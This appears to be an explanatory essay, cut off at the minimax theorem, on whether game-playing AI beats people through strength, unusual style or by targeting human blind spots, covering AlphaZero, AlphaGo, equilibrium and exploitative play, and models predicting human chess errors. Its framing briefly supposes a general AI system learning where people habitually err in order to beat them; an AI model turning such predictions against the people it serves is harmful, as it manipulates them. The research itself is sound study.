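# Whether AI systems that optimise differently from humans would exploit human blind spots

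## What would it mean for a machine to exploit a human blind spot?

A human blind spot is a kind of situation in which people make predictable mistakes, even when they have the skill and time to avoid them. Board games are a good place to study whether machines exploit such mistakes, because programs already play some of them better than people do and the moves are on record. Deep Blue, a chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one in 2016. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts that commentators found a few of AlphaGo's moves highly surprising, and that some called them beautiful. Strong chess programs also give up pieces, or leave a tense position unresolved, where a trained player would not.

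People have drawn lessons from these games about AI more widely. A general AI system, one that acts across many domains, might also look for good actions by methods unlike human thought. It could then beat people by finding what they habitually overlook or simply by being better, and the two are easy to confuse. Telling them apart requires a little knowledge of chess programming and game theory.

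### How an engine chooses a move

An engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. Most engines combine search and evaluation, a design that goes back to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing in the early 1950s. Search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and evaluation gives each position the search reaches a number that estimates how good it is.

For a long time the number mostly reflected material, the pieces a player has. Chess players count a pawn as 1, a knight or a bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Suppose White can take a pawn with a knight, but Black can then capture the knight. White gains 1 and loses 3, for a total of −2. A quiet alternative keeps the count at 0. The engine scores each of its moves by the value left after the opponent's best reply, then plays the move with the highest score, here the quiet one. Programmers call this procedure minimax.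 The engine repeats it, looking one half-move deeper each time, until its time runs out.

The number of possible chess positions grows very fast as a program looks further ahead. White has 20 possible moves at the start of a game, and players usually have more in the middle of one. According to the documentation of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, a program that examined every line could search only perhaps eight to ten half-moves deep, even at millions of positions a second. Stockfish therefore discards most moves after a shallow search and follows forcing moves, such as checks, further than the rest. At a depth of 50, it considers on average about one and a half moves per half-move. As a result, it occasionally misses a short checkmate that a complete search would find.

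Minimax was a poor fit for Go. Go programs progressed after 2006 through Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play instead of trying them all. AlphaGo combined that method with neural networks.

Since version 15.1, released in 2022, an advantage of +1 in Stockfish has meant a 50% chance of winning rather than one pawn. The engine evaluates a sacrifice, which gives up material for something else such as an attack on the king, by its expected result, like any other move. The developers fitted the scale to games Stockfish played against itself, so it assumes an opponent as strong as the engine. According to Stockfish's documentation, a position with a negative evaluation could still be won against a weak opponent.

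Self-play training depends even less on people. A program plays games against copies of itself, adjusts its network so that its estimates fit the results better, and plays again with the new network. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess this way without any human games. Stockfish 19, the 2026 release, learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from another engine, Leela. Neither kind of training rewards a program for predicting what a person would do.

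### What a rating measures

The Elo rating is a number for playing strength from which one can compute the expected score between two players. A win counts 1 and a draw ½. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

1/(1+10^((Rb−Ra)/400))

A player rated 2000 has an expected score of about 0.91 against one rated 1600, because the exponent is −400/400 = −1 and 1/(1+0.1) ≈ 0.91. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, call this "an enormous advantage". They put most amateurs between 1000 and 2000 and the world's best few players above 2800. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points on its predecessor, which by the same formula gives it an expected score of up to about 0.56 against that version.

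Ratings only compare players within a group that plays one another. Stockfish 15.1 had a rating above 4000 on some lists, but those lists rank engines against other engines. Placing it on the human scale would require a person to play it until they had at least a few draws and wins, which its developers now consider almost impossible.

The formula also gives each player a single number, which doesn't account for style. If a program scored much better against people than its results against other engines would predict, something besides general strength would be affecting its results.

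### Blind spots, weakness and slips

A beginner who loses a rook ending because nobody has taught them how to play it is weak at rook endings. Study will fix that, and the same player will be weak at many other things. In a slip, by contrast, a player who knows what to do fails to do it once. The best-known slip in computer chess happened in Bonn in 2006. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, had been pressing for an advantage against the engine Deep Fritz when he moved his queen and allowed checkmate on the next move.

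*Invisible Chess Moves* by Yochanan Afek and Emmanuel Neiman (New In Chess, second edition, 2012) collects examples of human blind spots, positions in which strong players missed a simple move. It generally leaves out fast games and errors under time pressure, so most of the players had enough time to decide. In a 2008 game against Vasily Ivanchuk, Peter Svidler had eight minutes left and could have won by moving a rook one square to attack the queen sideways, with an undefended bishop behind her. He settled for a draw. Afek and Neiman say that even grandmasters find horizontal moves harder to see than vertical ones, and backward moves harder than forward ones.

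Afek and Neiman's best argument that these missed moves are more than slips is that both players often miss the same one. If each player overlooked a given winning move once in a hundred times, independently and at random, both would overlook it once in ten thousand. Frequent double misses therefore suggest that something in the position makes the move hard for trained players in general to see. But the examples are hand-picked, so they are better as illustrations than as evidence of how common blind spots are. Blind spots are also hard to separate from slips, because slips may follow patterns too. Afek and Neiman note that Kramnik, like Tigran Petrosian when he left his queen to be taken in 1956, had dominated the game and then ignored his opponent's first real threat.

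Claiming that a machine exploits a human blind spot requires a standard for what counts as an error. Anderson and colleagues count a chess move as an error if it worsens the result that would follow from best play by both sides, for instance by turning a forced win into a draw. Computers have worked out that result for every position with six or fewer pieces. For these positions, researchers can separate the effects of the player's skill, the time available and the position's difficulty, and check whether some positions produce errors regardless of who is playing or how long they think. For most positions with more pieces, nobody knows the true result, so researchers have to rely on a chess engine's evaluation instead.

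### Equilibrium play and best response

Game theorists have long asked whether to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Equilibrium play guarantees the best result against an opponent who answers perfectly. A best response scores the most against one particular opponent, taking that opponent's mistakes into account.

In an invented game with some luck in it, a losing player has two possible moves. One is sound and wins 10% of the time against anyone. The other is a trap that loses to a single reply, which 30% of people find, and wins against every other reply.

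| Chance of winning | Against a perfect opponent | When 30% of people find the reply | When 90% find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound move | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Trap | 0% | 70% | 10% |

An equilibrium strategy plays the sound move because a perfect opponent always finds the reply to the trap, but a best response to people plays the trap. If a fraction q of people find the reply, the trap wins with probability 1 − q. It beats the sound move as long as 1 − q is more than 0.1, meaning that fewer than 90% of people find the reply.

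The threshold is so high because the player has little to lose. A player who is behind has more reason to gamble on an opponent's error than one who is ahead. If the sound move had won 80% of the time, the same trap would have been a mistake, even though it still worked on 70% of people.

Equilibrium play wins less than it could against a fallible opponent, and the trap wins less than it could against someone who knows the answer. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines the first shortfall, against a fixed opponent, as the best-response score minus the equilibrium score, which here is 70 − 10 = 60 percentage points. The second is the 10 points by which the trap trails the sound move, which game theorists call the strategy's exploitability. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, measured both the gain and the loss from leaving equilibrium play in a six-card version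 of poker. They trained a program to move away from equilibrium play when its opponent looked weak. Compared with equilibrium play, it won 0.82 big blinds (the unit of stake) more per hand against a wildly aggressive opponent, but did 0.17 worse against one that called somewhat too often. The opponents were programs with built-in biases, not people.

Because chess has no element of chance, every move in a lost position loses against perfect play, so equilibrium play in the strict sense gives no reason to prefer one move to another. Anderson and colleagues exclude lost positions from their data because the player to move cannot make the result any worse. Against a person, though, the choice of move may matter a great deal. The Leela odds programs play from lost positions, since they start games against humans without a queen or another piece.

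A real player also has to guess how the opponent will reply. In his doctoral thesis, *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, Jansen (1992) asked when it is worth playing a move that one knows to be worse. He used the term speculative play for departing from equilibrium play to take advantage of an opponent's expected mistakes, which later writers on poker call exploitative play. In his model, the player chooses between the correct move and an inferior one, and the opponent then answers correctly or errs. The inferior move is worth considering only if the player expects the opponent to err after it but to answer the correct move correctly. If that prediction is right, the player gains what the opponent loses by erring, minus what the player gave up by choosing the inferior move.

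Suppose the opponent errs half the time, and a fraction e of the player's predictions are wrong. The inferior move then leads to an error with probability 1 − e, while the correct move would have led to one anyway with probability e. The inferior move is worth playing if the opponent's error loses more than 1/(1 − 2e) times what the move gives up. If a quarter of the predictions are wrong, the error must lose more than twice as much. If half are wrong, the player is only guessing, and the inferior move is never worth playing. It is also not worth playing against an opponent who never errs, or one who always errs, even after the correct move. In this model, exploitative play is most useful against opponents of middling strength whose habits the player knows well.

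However, some traps don't weaken the position of the player who sets them. Noughts and crosses is a draw with perfect play whether the first player starts in the centre or in a corner. After a centre start, four of the eight replies hold the draw, but after a corner start, only the centre reply does. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) uses the corner start as its example of adapting to an opponent's mistakes without leaving optimal play. In Jansen's model, when two moves are equally good, it always helps to pick the one more likely to bring an error, provided the predictions are better than chance. So a program can exploit human mistakes while playing only moves that a perfect opponent couldn't punish.

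### Stronger, different, or aimed at people

When a machine beats a person with a move that looks absurd, people tend to claim that the machine is stronger, that it plays differently, and that it aims at human errors, but each of these claims can be true without the others.

A chess machine is stronger if its moves get better results against good opponents of any sort, including other engines. It can be strong without any knowledge of people but, as Jansen points out, it can do better than the result of perfect play only if its opponent errs. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, every game a person loses from the starting position contains a human error. Finding that error afterwards is not evidence that the machine sought it or that it comes from a blind spot.

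A machine plays differently from people when it chooses different moves and so reaches different positions. This is not an advantage in itself, since a program that moved at random would also play very differently from people, and it would lose. But unfamiliar positions may make people play worse. Jansen conjectured in 1992 that a program that imitates human play steers towards positions its opponent has practised, while an odd move may lead to a position the opponent has never seen. If he is right, a machine could benefit from human limits by accident, just because it did not learn the game from people.

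Aiming at a blind spot requires some model of how people go wrong, even one as crude as a setting that treats the opponent as weaker. It can also conflict with playing the strongest move. Chess programs of Jansen's time sometimes gave up material for no visible reason, which would have looked to a spectator like a deep sacrifice. They were avoiding a checkmate that their human opponents could not possibly have found. These moves were correct by the standard of minimax, but they gave up material for nothing against those opponents.

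The claims also lead to different predictions. A program that wins through strength should keep its advantage when a strong engine replaces the human opponent. One that wins by aiming at people should lose part of its advantage, unless none of its traps required a weaker move. If a machine wins because its style is unfamiliar, its advantage should shrink as people get used to that style, or when it has to choose equally good moves that look human. A general system that relied on strength could beat people while knowing nothing about them, but one that relied on their blind spots would first have to learn where those are, from records of human behaviour or from dealing with people directly.

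## How differently do the strongest game programs play?

People who argue that machines have a style of their own usually cite AlphaZero's chess or one move AlphaGo played in 2016. These are good tests of the claim because DeepMind published enough about both programs to show where their unusual moves came from.

### AlphaZero's match against Stockfish

Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability and estimates the expected result on a scale from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win. The search mainly explores moves that the network rates as probable or that have led to good positions so far, but it also explores some moves it has rarely tried.

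*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes training AlphaZero's chess network from random settings in about nine hours. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, who studied the program with DeepMind's help, report in *Game Changer* (2019) that it played 44 million games against itself in that time, at about 40 milliseconds a move. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, without having seen any of Stockfish's games.

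After training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer championship, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. Its score of 57% corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points, although Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the scale. The two programs also ran on different hardware, which may explain part of the margin. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and it also beat a newer version from January 2018.

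AlphaZero's style attracted more attention than its score. In a game that Sadler and Regan call "Risky rooks", AlphaZero was already two pawns behind when it gave up a rook for a knight on move 47, a trade chess players call an exchange sacrifice. Stockfish had just put its queen in the corner, and AlphaZero used its own queen and remaining rook to trap it behind Stockfish's pawns. The trapped queen stayed there until move 56, when Stockfish gave it up for the rook, and AlphaZero won four moves later.

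In another game, AlphaZero gave away an advanced pawn that Sadler had considered one of its strongest assets. While Stockfish's knight went to take it, AlphaZero's pawns on the other side of the board restricted the white king, which was still in the corner when Stockfish lost. Sadler and Regan find that in many of the games AlphaZero gives up material to make its own pieces more mobile and its opponent's less so. A piece that can't reach the fighting contributes little to it, so a player with less material overall may still have the stronger force where the fighting is.

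### Why self-play leads to sacrifices

During training, AlphaZero's network adjusts its weights θ to make the following quantity small:

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of a game (+1, 0 or −1) and v is the result the network predicted. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the probabilities the search produced. The last term keeps the weights small, and none of the terms includes material.

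Suppose White can either make a quiet move or give up a rook for a knight. The table gives invented results for self-play games continued from each choice. The sacrifice appears twice, once where it leaves Black's pieces shut in and once in a similar position where they remain free.

| White's choice | Material | Won | Drawn | Lost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0 | 25% | 60% | 15% | +0.10 |
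| Sacrifice, Black's pieces shut in | −2 | 45% | 35% | 20% | +0.25 |
| Sacrifice, Black's pieces free | −2 | 15% | 35% | 50% | −0.35 |

The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average result. If the network can tell the two positions apart, it will learn to value the sacrifice at 0.45 − 0.20 = +0.25 when Black's pieces are shut in and at 0.15 − 0.50 = −0.35 when they are free. It will therefore prefer the sacrifice to the quiet move only in the first position. White loses two points of material in both positions, but the loss affects the network's valuation only as far as it changes results.

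The Stockfish of 2016 instead added up features of the position, such as material and mobility, using weights its developers had tuned. If such an engine counted −2 for the exchange and at most +1.2 for mobility, it would put the sacrifice at −0.8 and play the quiet move. Raising the weight on mobility wouldn't have easily fixed this. Matthew Lai, an engineer at DeepMind, told Sadler and Regan that traditional engines apply such bonuses to almost every position alike, so a large one would do harm wherever mobility mattered less. A neural network can value mobility according to everything else on the board. An older engine could still find a sacrifice if its search reached a position where the material had been won back, but the benefits of AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices often came too late for that.

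AlphaZero's search may add to the effect. Stockfish gives a position the value of the best line it has found, while AlphaZero averages over all the lines it has examined, giving more weight to those it examined most. Sadler and Regan think this steers the program towards positions that are promising in general, before it has found a concrete win. The search also corrects the network's initial estimates. In one position from the match, the network gave a bishop move a probability of 30% and a pawn advance 10%. After a very short search, the pawn advance had an expected score of 87%, against 60% for the bishop move, and AlphaZero eventually advanced the pawn.

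AlphaZero always trains against an opponent as strong as itself, so a sacrifice keeps a high value only if it works against good defence. The sacrifices that made AlphaZero famous also worked against another engine, so human blind spots can't easily explain their success.

### Move 37

Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo was first trained on human games. Its developers trained a network to predict a player's next move, then improved the program through self-play. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Sadler and Regan in an interview (*Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI*, 2019) that an early version of the network predicted a professional's move correctly about 55% of the time. Such a network can also estimate how unusual a move is.

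In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo left a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and played move 37 elsewhere, just beneath a single white stone. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a *Wired* report that the commentators "couldn't even begin to evaluate the merits of the move". Fan Hui, the European champion, said he had never seen a human play it. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. That figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations, according to a text by Fan Hui published by Google Arts & Culture.

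The 1-in-10,000 figure is less informative than it sounds. It is an estimate from a network, which may predict common moves fairly well but be poor at telling a 1-in-10,000 move from a 1-in-1,000 one. AlphaGo also had more than 300 legal moves to choose from, many of them so bad that hardly any trained player would have considered them. Those moves would get very low estimates too, so move 37 was remarkable because it was good as well as improbable.

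Google put the odds of a human playing Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game at 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Lee played it anyway, and it won him the game. Improbability alone therefore doesn't make a move inhuman.

Google's account also suggests that people miss such moves because they "either have been trained not to play or would not consider" them. Move 37 seems to be one that people are trained not to play, since Fan Hui said it went against all conventional teaching. Habits that come from teaching can change when the teaching changes, and Go players have studied the move ever since.

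### Is AlphaZero's chess alien?

Hassabis, a strong chess player, told a conference in December 2017 that AlphaZero plays "in a third, almost alien, way", unlike either a human or a program. One of his examples, according to MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero’s “Alien” Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI*, was a game in which it offered a bishop and its queen for a positional advantage. He speculated that it benefited from not assigning values to pieces. Quanta Magazine (2018) quotes the Danish grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen comparing its games to a visit from a superior species.

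In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including the former world champion Kramnik, searched the network for concepts that people use. Their method relies on the formulas for many human concepts that conventional engines already contain, such as the one Stockfish 8 used to score a position for mobility. The researchers passed 100,000 positions from human games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activity in each of its 20 layers. They then fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the mobility score from the activity of one layer, and tested it on held-back positions. If a probe predicts well, the layer contains information about mobility in an easily readable form.

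McGrath and colleagues repeated this for each layer, for many stages of training and for more than 100 concepts. They also ran the probes on the raw board position and on the untrained network, to check that any success came from what the network had learned. The probes predicted many concepts, from king safety to the threat of checkmate, with high but imperfect accuracy. For many of them, accuracy was low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then rose quickly.

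Hassabis's guess about piece values did not hold up well. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's evaluation from the difference in pieces alone, the best-fitting weights were close to the conventional piece values. The program had learned these values itself, which makes sense because the player with more material usually wins. But the values are averages, and AlphaZero departs from them in particular positions. Doggers points out in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that later in training, material became less important to the network's evaluation, and mobility and king safety became more so.

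Kramnik compared games between versions of AlphaZero from four stages of training. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, largely because it valued the pieces more accurately. But the 32,000-step version tended to underestimate the long-term sacrifices of the 64,000-step version. The 128,000-step version sometimes accepted these sacrifices, defended well and won with its extra material. So as AlphaZero improved, it became more willing to give up pieces and also better at judging when a sacrifice would fail.

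The probes show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. The positions also came from human games, where human concepts are most likely to fit. The concepts mostly appeared in the earlier layers. When McGrath and colleagues used another method to identify patterns of activity without specifying concepts in advance, they could not explain most of what it found in the later layers.

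Some of the unexplained part may be foreign to people. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) compared AlphaZero's games with human games and found features that the human games lack. Kramnik told Doggers he had the impression that some patterns that are important in AlphaZero's play make little sense to humans. Because the program is so strong, he suspected that people were missing something.

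AlphaZero's choice of openings is weaker evidence of an alien style. McGrath and colleagues found that centuries ago human players overwhelmingly preferred one first move and gradually added others, whereas AlphaZero began with all of them and narrowed them down. But separate training runs of AlphaZero also differed. In a well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two runs gave about 90% of their probability to a knight move, and two gave almost as much to a pawn move. Human experts consider the two moves about equally good, so the runs differed much as two grandmasters with different tastes might.

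### Sacrifices before AlphaZero

Giving up material for lasting pressure is also an old human idea. At the 1953 Zurich tournament, before any computer had played a full game of chess, Tigran Petrosian moved a rook to a square where Samuel Reshevsky's bishop could take it. In return he got a strong central square for his knight and a solid blockade, but no immediate attack, and he drew a difficult game.

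Sadler compared AlphaZero's games to the lost notebooks of a great attacking player such as Alexander Alekhine, who died in 1946. He and Regan also compared the game with the imprisoned queen to one that Judit Polgar won in 2000, in which her queen tied down the enemy king and rook. Garry Kasparov was pleased that AlphaZero's dynamic style was "much like my own", as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero*, the article that accompanied their paper.

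Much of the rest of AlphaZero's chess is also familiar. Sadler and Regan say it largely matches the accepted wisdom of the past 200 years, though it breaks some positional rules. Silver and colleagues found that it rediscovered common human openings. Players who called it alien were often comparing it with other programs. Sadler thought traditional engines tended to play aimlessly when a position offered nothing concrete to calculate, while AlphaZero played with a "very human sense of consistent purpose". AlphaZero probably differs from grandmasters in how readily and accurately it sacrifices material. But Sadler selected the best-known games, so we can't tell from them how much more often it sacrifices than a grandmaster would.

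### How today's engines compare

The contrast between AlphaZero and conventional engines is now out of date. In 2024, Stockfish's developers removed the last of its handcrafted evaluation, and a neural network now evaluates every position. According to the Stockfish documentation, the new evaluation is "much less tied to material value" than the old one. In version 18, the network also takes as direct input which pieces are under threat, so the evaluation can account for threats before any further search.

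Leela, the other leading engine of this kind, is an open-source program based on the AlphaZero paper. Its network estimates results and suggests moves, and it examines far fewer positions than Stockfish. The two engines still search differently, but both now evaluate a position mainly by its likely result. Their evaluations also partly overlap because Stockfish 19 was trained on Leela's scores. Stockfish is now much less likely to reject an exchange sacrifice that its 2016 version would have rejected.

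People and engines differ in degree in how they treat material. Both use roughly the same piece values and depart from them for activity or an attack, but engines judge better when to do so. Rare moves such as move 37 are also a difference of degree, because people can find them but seldom do. The features of AlphaZero's games that human games lack are better candidates for a difference in kind, though researchers have explained only some of them.

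The strongest programs differ most clearly from humans in how much they calculate. Silver and colleagues estimate that a grandmaster considers hundreds of possibilities before a move, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a conventional engine tens of millions. On the best hardware, Stockfish can now search more than 500 million positions a second. Hassabis told Sadler and Regan that people can't learn much from an engine's calculation, because human brains did not evolve for that kind of work. People can learn strategic ideas, as chess players did with the exchange sacrifice long before AlphaZero, but they still have to calculate whether an idea works in a given position.

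## Which mistakes do people make predictably?

A program can target human mistakes only if they follow a pattern. If people erred at random, it could only play well and wait for mistakes. Psychologists have looked for such patterns by giving chess players specially chosen problems, and computer scientists have looked for them in millions of recorded games.

### When a familiar solution hides a better one

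The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar idea keeps people from finding a better one. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tested it on strong chess players in two papers published in 2008. They asked the players to find the quickest checkmate in a position with two solutions. One was a five-move smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. Many experts found the smothered mate and missed the shorter one.

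The researchers also used a nearly identical position in which the smothered mate didn't work. Without the familiar solution to distract them, players were much better at finding the three-move mate. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet estimate that the familiar solution lowered experts' performance to that of players three standard deviations (about 600 rating points) weaker.

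*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* tracked chess players' eye movements. After finding the smothered mate, the players said they were searching for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they had already found.

This is close to a pure blind spot, because players of the same strength could find the move once the familiar idea was gone. Stronger players were less prone to the effect, though. We also can't tell from the experiment how often such positions come up in play. In a real game, missing the shorter mate would not have changed the result, since both solutions win.

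### Which positions produce errors

Anderson and colleagues studied errors that did change the result. They took the solved positions, those with six or fewer pieces, from about 200 million amateur games on an internet server and a million games between top players. This gave them 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

Their main measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are errors. They found that a simple formula roughly describes how often people go wrong. If a position has n legal moves, of which b are errors, and a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given error, the chance of an error is

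b/(c(n − b) + b)

The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. With 20 legal moves, 10 of them errors, the formula gives an amateur a 6% chance of choosing an error and a top player a 1% chance. If 19 of the 20 are errors, the chances rise to 56% and 16%.

Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict individual errors by amateurs in three-minute games. Half the decisions in their sample were errors, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Features of the position gave 75% accuracy, the two players' ratings 55% and the time left on the clock 53%. Adding ratings and time to the features of the position did not improve the prediction. Players rated 2700 made errors more often in positions where 90% of the moves were bad than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. Skill still mattered. Among people facing the same position, ratings alone gave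 62% accuracy.

The 75% figure is weaker evidence of blind spots than it looks. Any player, even a program that moves at random, is likely to err in a position where most moves are errors, so the result mostly shows that people make more mistakes when more of the available moves are mistakes.

In several positions that thousands of people had faced, stronger players did no better than weaker ones, and in several others they made more errors. In the second group, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so the stronger players were not gambling. Perhaps they had learned a rule that usually works and applied it where it fails, like the experts who saw only the smothered mate. Anderson and colleagues, who call such positions surprising, did not test this explanation.

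The researchers also showed 720 people pairs of chess positions and asked them to guess in which one White had made a mistake. The participants were right 69% of the time, and the researchers' model 79%. The model had the advantage of access to data on which moves were errors, but it had almost no other information about chess. So even a crude statistical model can predict human errors better than many chess players can.

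### Programs that predict human moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a human-imitation model, which is a network trained to predict the move a person would play rather than the best move. Maia has the same kind of network as AlphaZero, but it learned from human games on the chess site Lichess instead of from self-play. The researchers trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Maia chooses its moves without searching ahead, and adding a small search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

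Maia's score was the percentage of moves where its first choice was the one the person had played. The test left out the first five moves by each player, which many people know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Maia matched between 46% and 52.9% of human moves, and each version did best on players close to its own rating band. Leela matched at most 46%, and Stockfish matched 33% to 41%.

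Chess sites often weaken an engine for human opponents by limiting how far it looks ahead, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that this doesn't make it play more like a weak person. They tried Stockfish at 15 different depths, and the deeper searches were generally better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level. A weakened engine's mistakes are different from the ones people make. These tests used a version of Stockfish with a handcrafted evaluation, so the exact figures may not hold for the current one.

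No model could come close to 100% accuracy, so Maia's 53% is better than it may sound. If 60% of players choose one move in a position and 40% choose another, even a perfect model with a single guess will be right only 60% of the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual accuracy score because it ignores this variation. To set a trap, a program needs the probability of each reply rather than a single guess, and human-imitation models estimate those probabilities too.

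Maia predicts good moves better than bad ones, so McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained separate networks to predict errors. They defined an error as a move that lowers a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, judging by Stockfish's evaluation. In a test where half the moves were errors, the best network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone. When it also had the players' ratings, the time left and Stockfish's evaluation, it reached 71.7%. Another network predicted whether more than a tenth of the people who faced a common position would make an error. It was more accurate, at 76.9%, probably because grouping many decisions averages out some of the noise.

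In Jansen's model of speculative play, when 28.3% of such predictions are wrong, an inferior move is worth playing only if the opponent's error would lose more than about 2.3 times what the move gives up. The comparison is rough because errors are less common in real games than in the test, but it suggests that a program could already benefit from predicting large mistakes, though probably not small ones.

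### Maia's successors

Maia-2 (2024) replaced the nine versions with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes ALLIE, which predicts the next move from the moves played so far, much as a language model predicts the next word. It learned from 91 million blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes. ALLIE also predicts how long a person will think, with a correlation of 0.70 between predicted and actual times, and it resigned in 86% of the positions where the human player did.

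Maia-3, from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), is now the most accurate general model. The table compares the models on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games.

| Model | Year | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the player's rating) | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| ALLIE without search | 2024 | 55.7% |
| ALLIE with search | 2024 | 55.9% |
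| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI did not design for chess, matched 53.7% of the moves in this test, more than Maia-2. Its training text presumably included many human games.

Part of the improvement since Maia-2 comes from using earlier positions in the game. A small version of Maia-3 matched 54.0% of players' moves when given only the current board and 55.4% when also given the previous seven positions. The earlier positions helped most with weaker players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier moves reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. Other researchers are trying to make such models easier to control, and *UniMaia* (2026) steers one with instructions in ordinary language.

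### What the models cannot yet predict

Six years of work raised accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues think there is little left to gain with weaker players, whose moves are simple but inconsistent, so accuracy levels off at around 50%. A model may be able to predict that such a player is likely to make a mistake, but not which one. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to learn, and larger networks improve accuracy more for these players.

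There is also much less data on the strongest players. Maia-3's training grouped everyone rated above 2600 together. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found that between 76% and 98% of the Lichess data from accounts rated above 3000, depending on the sample, came from engines or from accounts that Lichess had flagged, mostly for cheating.

Carlson's program, Matilda, takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely and adjusts their probabilities using Stockfish's evaluations. For players rated above 3000, this raised the share of correct first guesses from 61.1% to 68.2%, but the improvement came from predicting good moves. Among players above 2800, Matilda's predictions were 34.5% better than Maia-3's when the player chose Stockfish's top move, on a measure that rewards giving the actual move a high probability. When the player chose another move, Matilda's predictions were 3.8% worse. A program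 would have to predict these other moves to exploit strong players, though not all of them are mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the vast majority of online games are fast, which makes it harder to model how people play when they have time to think. Maia-3 learned only from blitz. In Carlson's tests on rapid games, which last somewhat longer, it matched between 52% and 61% of moves, depending on the players' ratings, but a tournament game can take hours. This matters for studying blind spots because errors in fast games include many slips that more time would have prevented. Time pressure may not explain most errors, though. In the three-minute games that Anderson and colleagues studied, the error rate rose sharply only when a player had less than about ten seconds left.

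Most of these models describe the average player at a given level. Predicting one person's moves takes much more data about that person. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) retrained Maia separately for each of 400 people who had played thousands of games. On average, the personal models matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of their player's moves than the best general version of Maia. With only 1,000 games per player, they did worse than the general version. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reduced the requirement to 20 games by starting from the model of a similar player, which raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%.

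The personal models also show that people have their own habits of error, in addition to those they share with others at their level. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify the player 98.3% of the time by checking which model predicted the moves best. When they used only the player's serious errors, they were right 98.9% of the time. A program that knew its opponent's games could in principle use both the individual and the shared habits.

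This still mostly doesn't work for the best players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' first attempts to model grandmasters did not bring the same gains. Matilda has since done somewhat better. On 373 moves by Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, its predictions were 6.2% better than Maia-3's, and 9.6% better once Carlson added a description of Carlsen's style learned from his earlier games. But the sample is small, and the games were fast.

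## Can a machine beat people without knowing anything about them?

A program needs a model such as Maia-3 only if it tries to exploit particular mistakes. In many games, it can instead compute a strategy that at least breaks even on average against anyone, and then gain from mistakes it never predicted.

### The minimax guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that such a game has a value, an average result that each player can secure whatever the other does. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, state the theorem in a form equivalent to

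max_a min_b u(a, b) = min_b max_a u(a, b)

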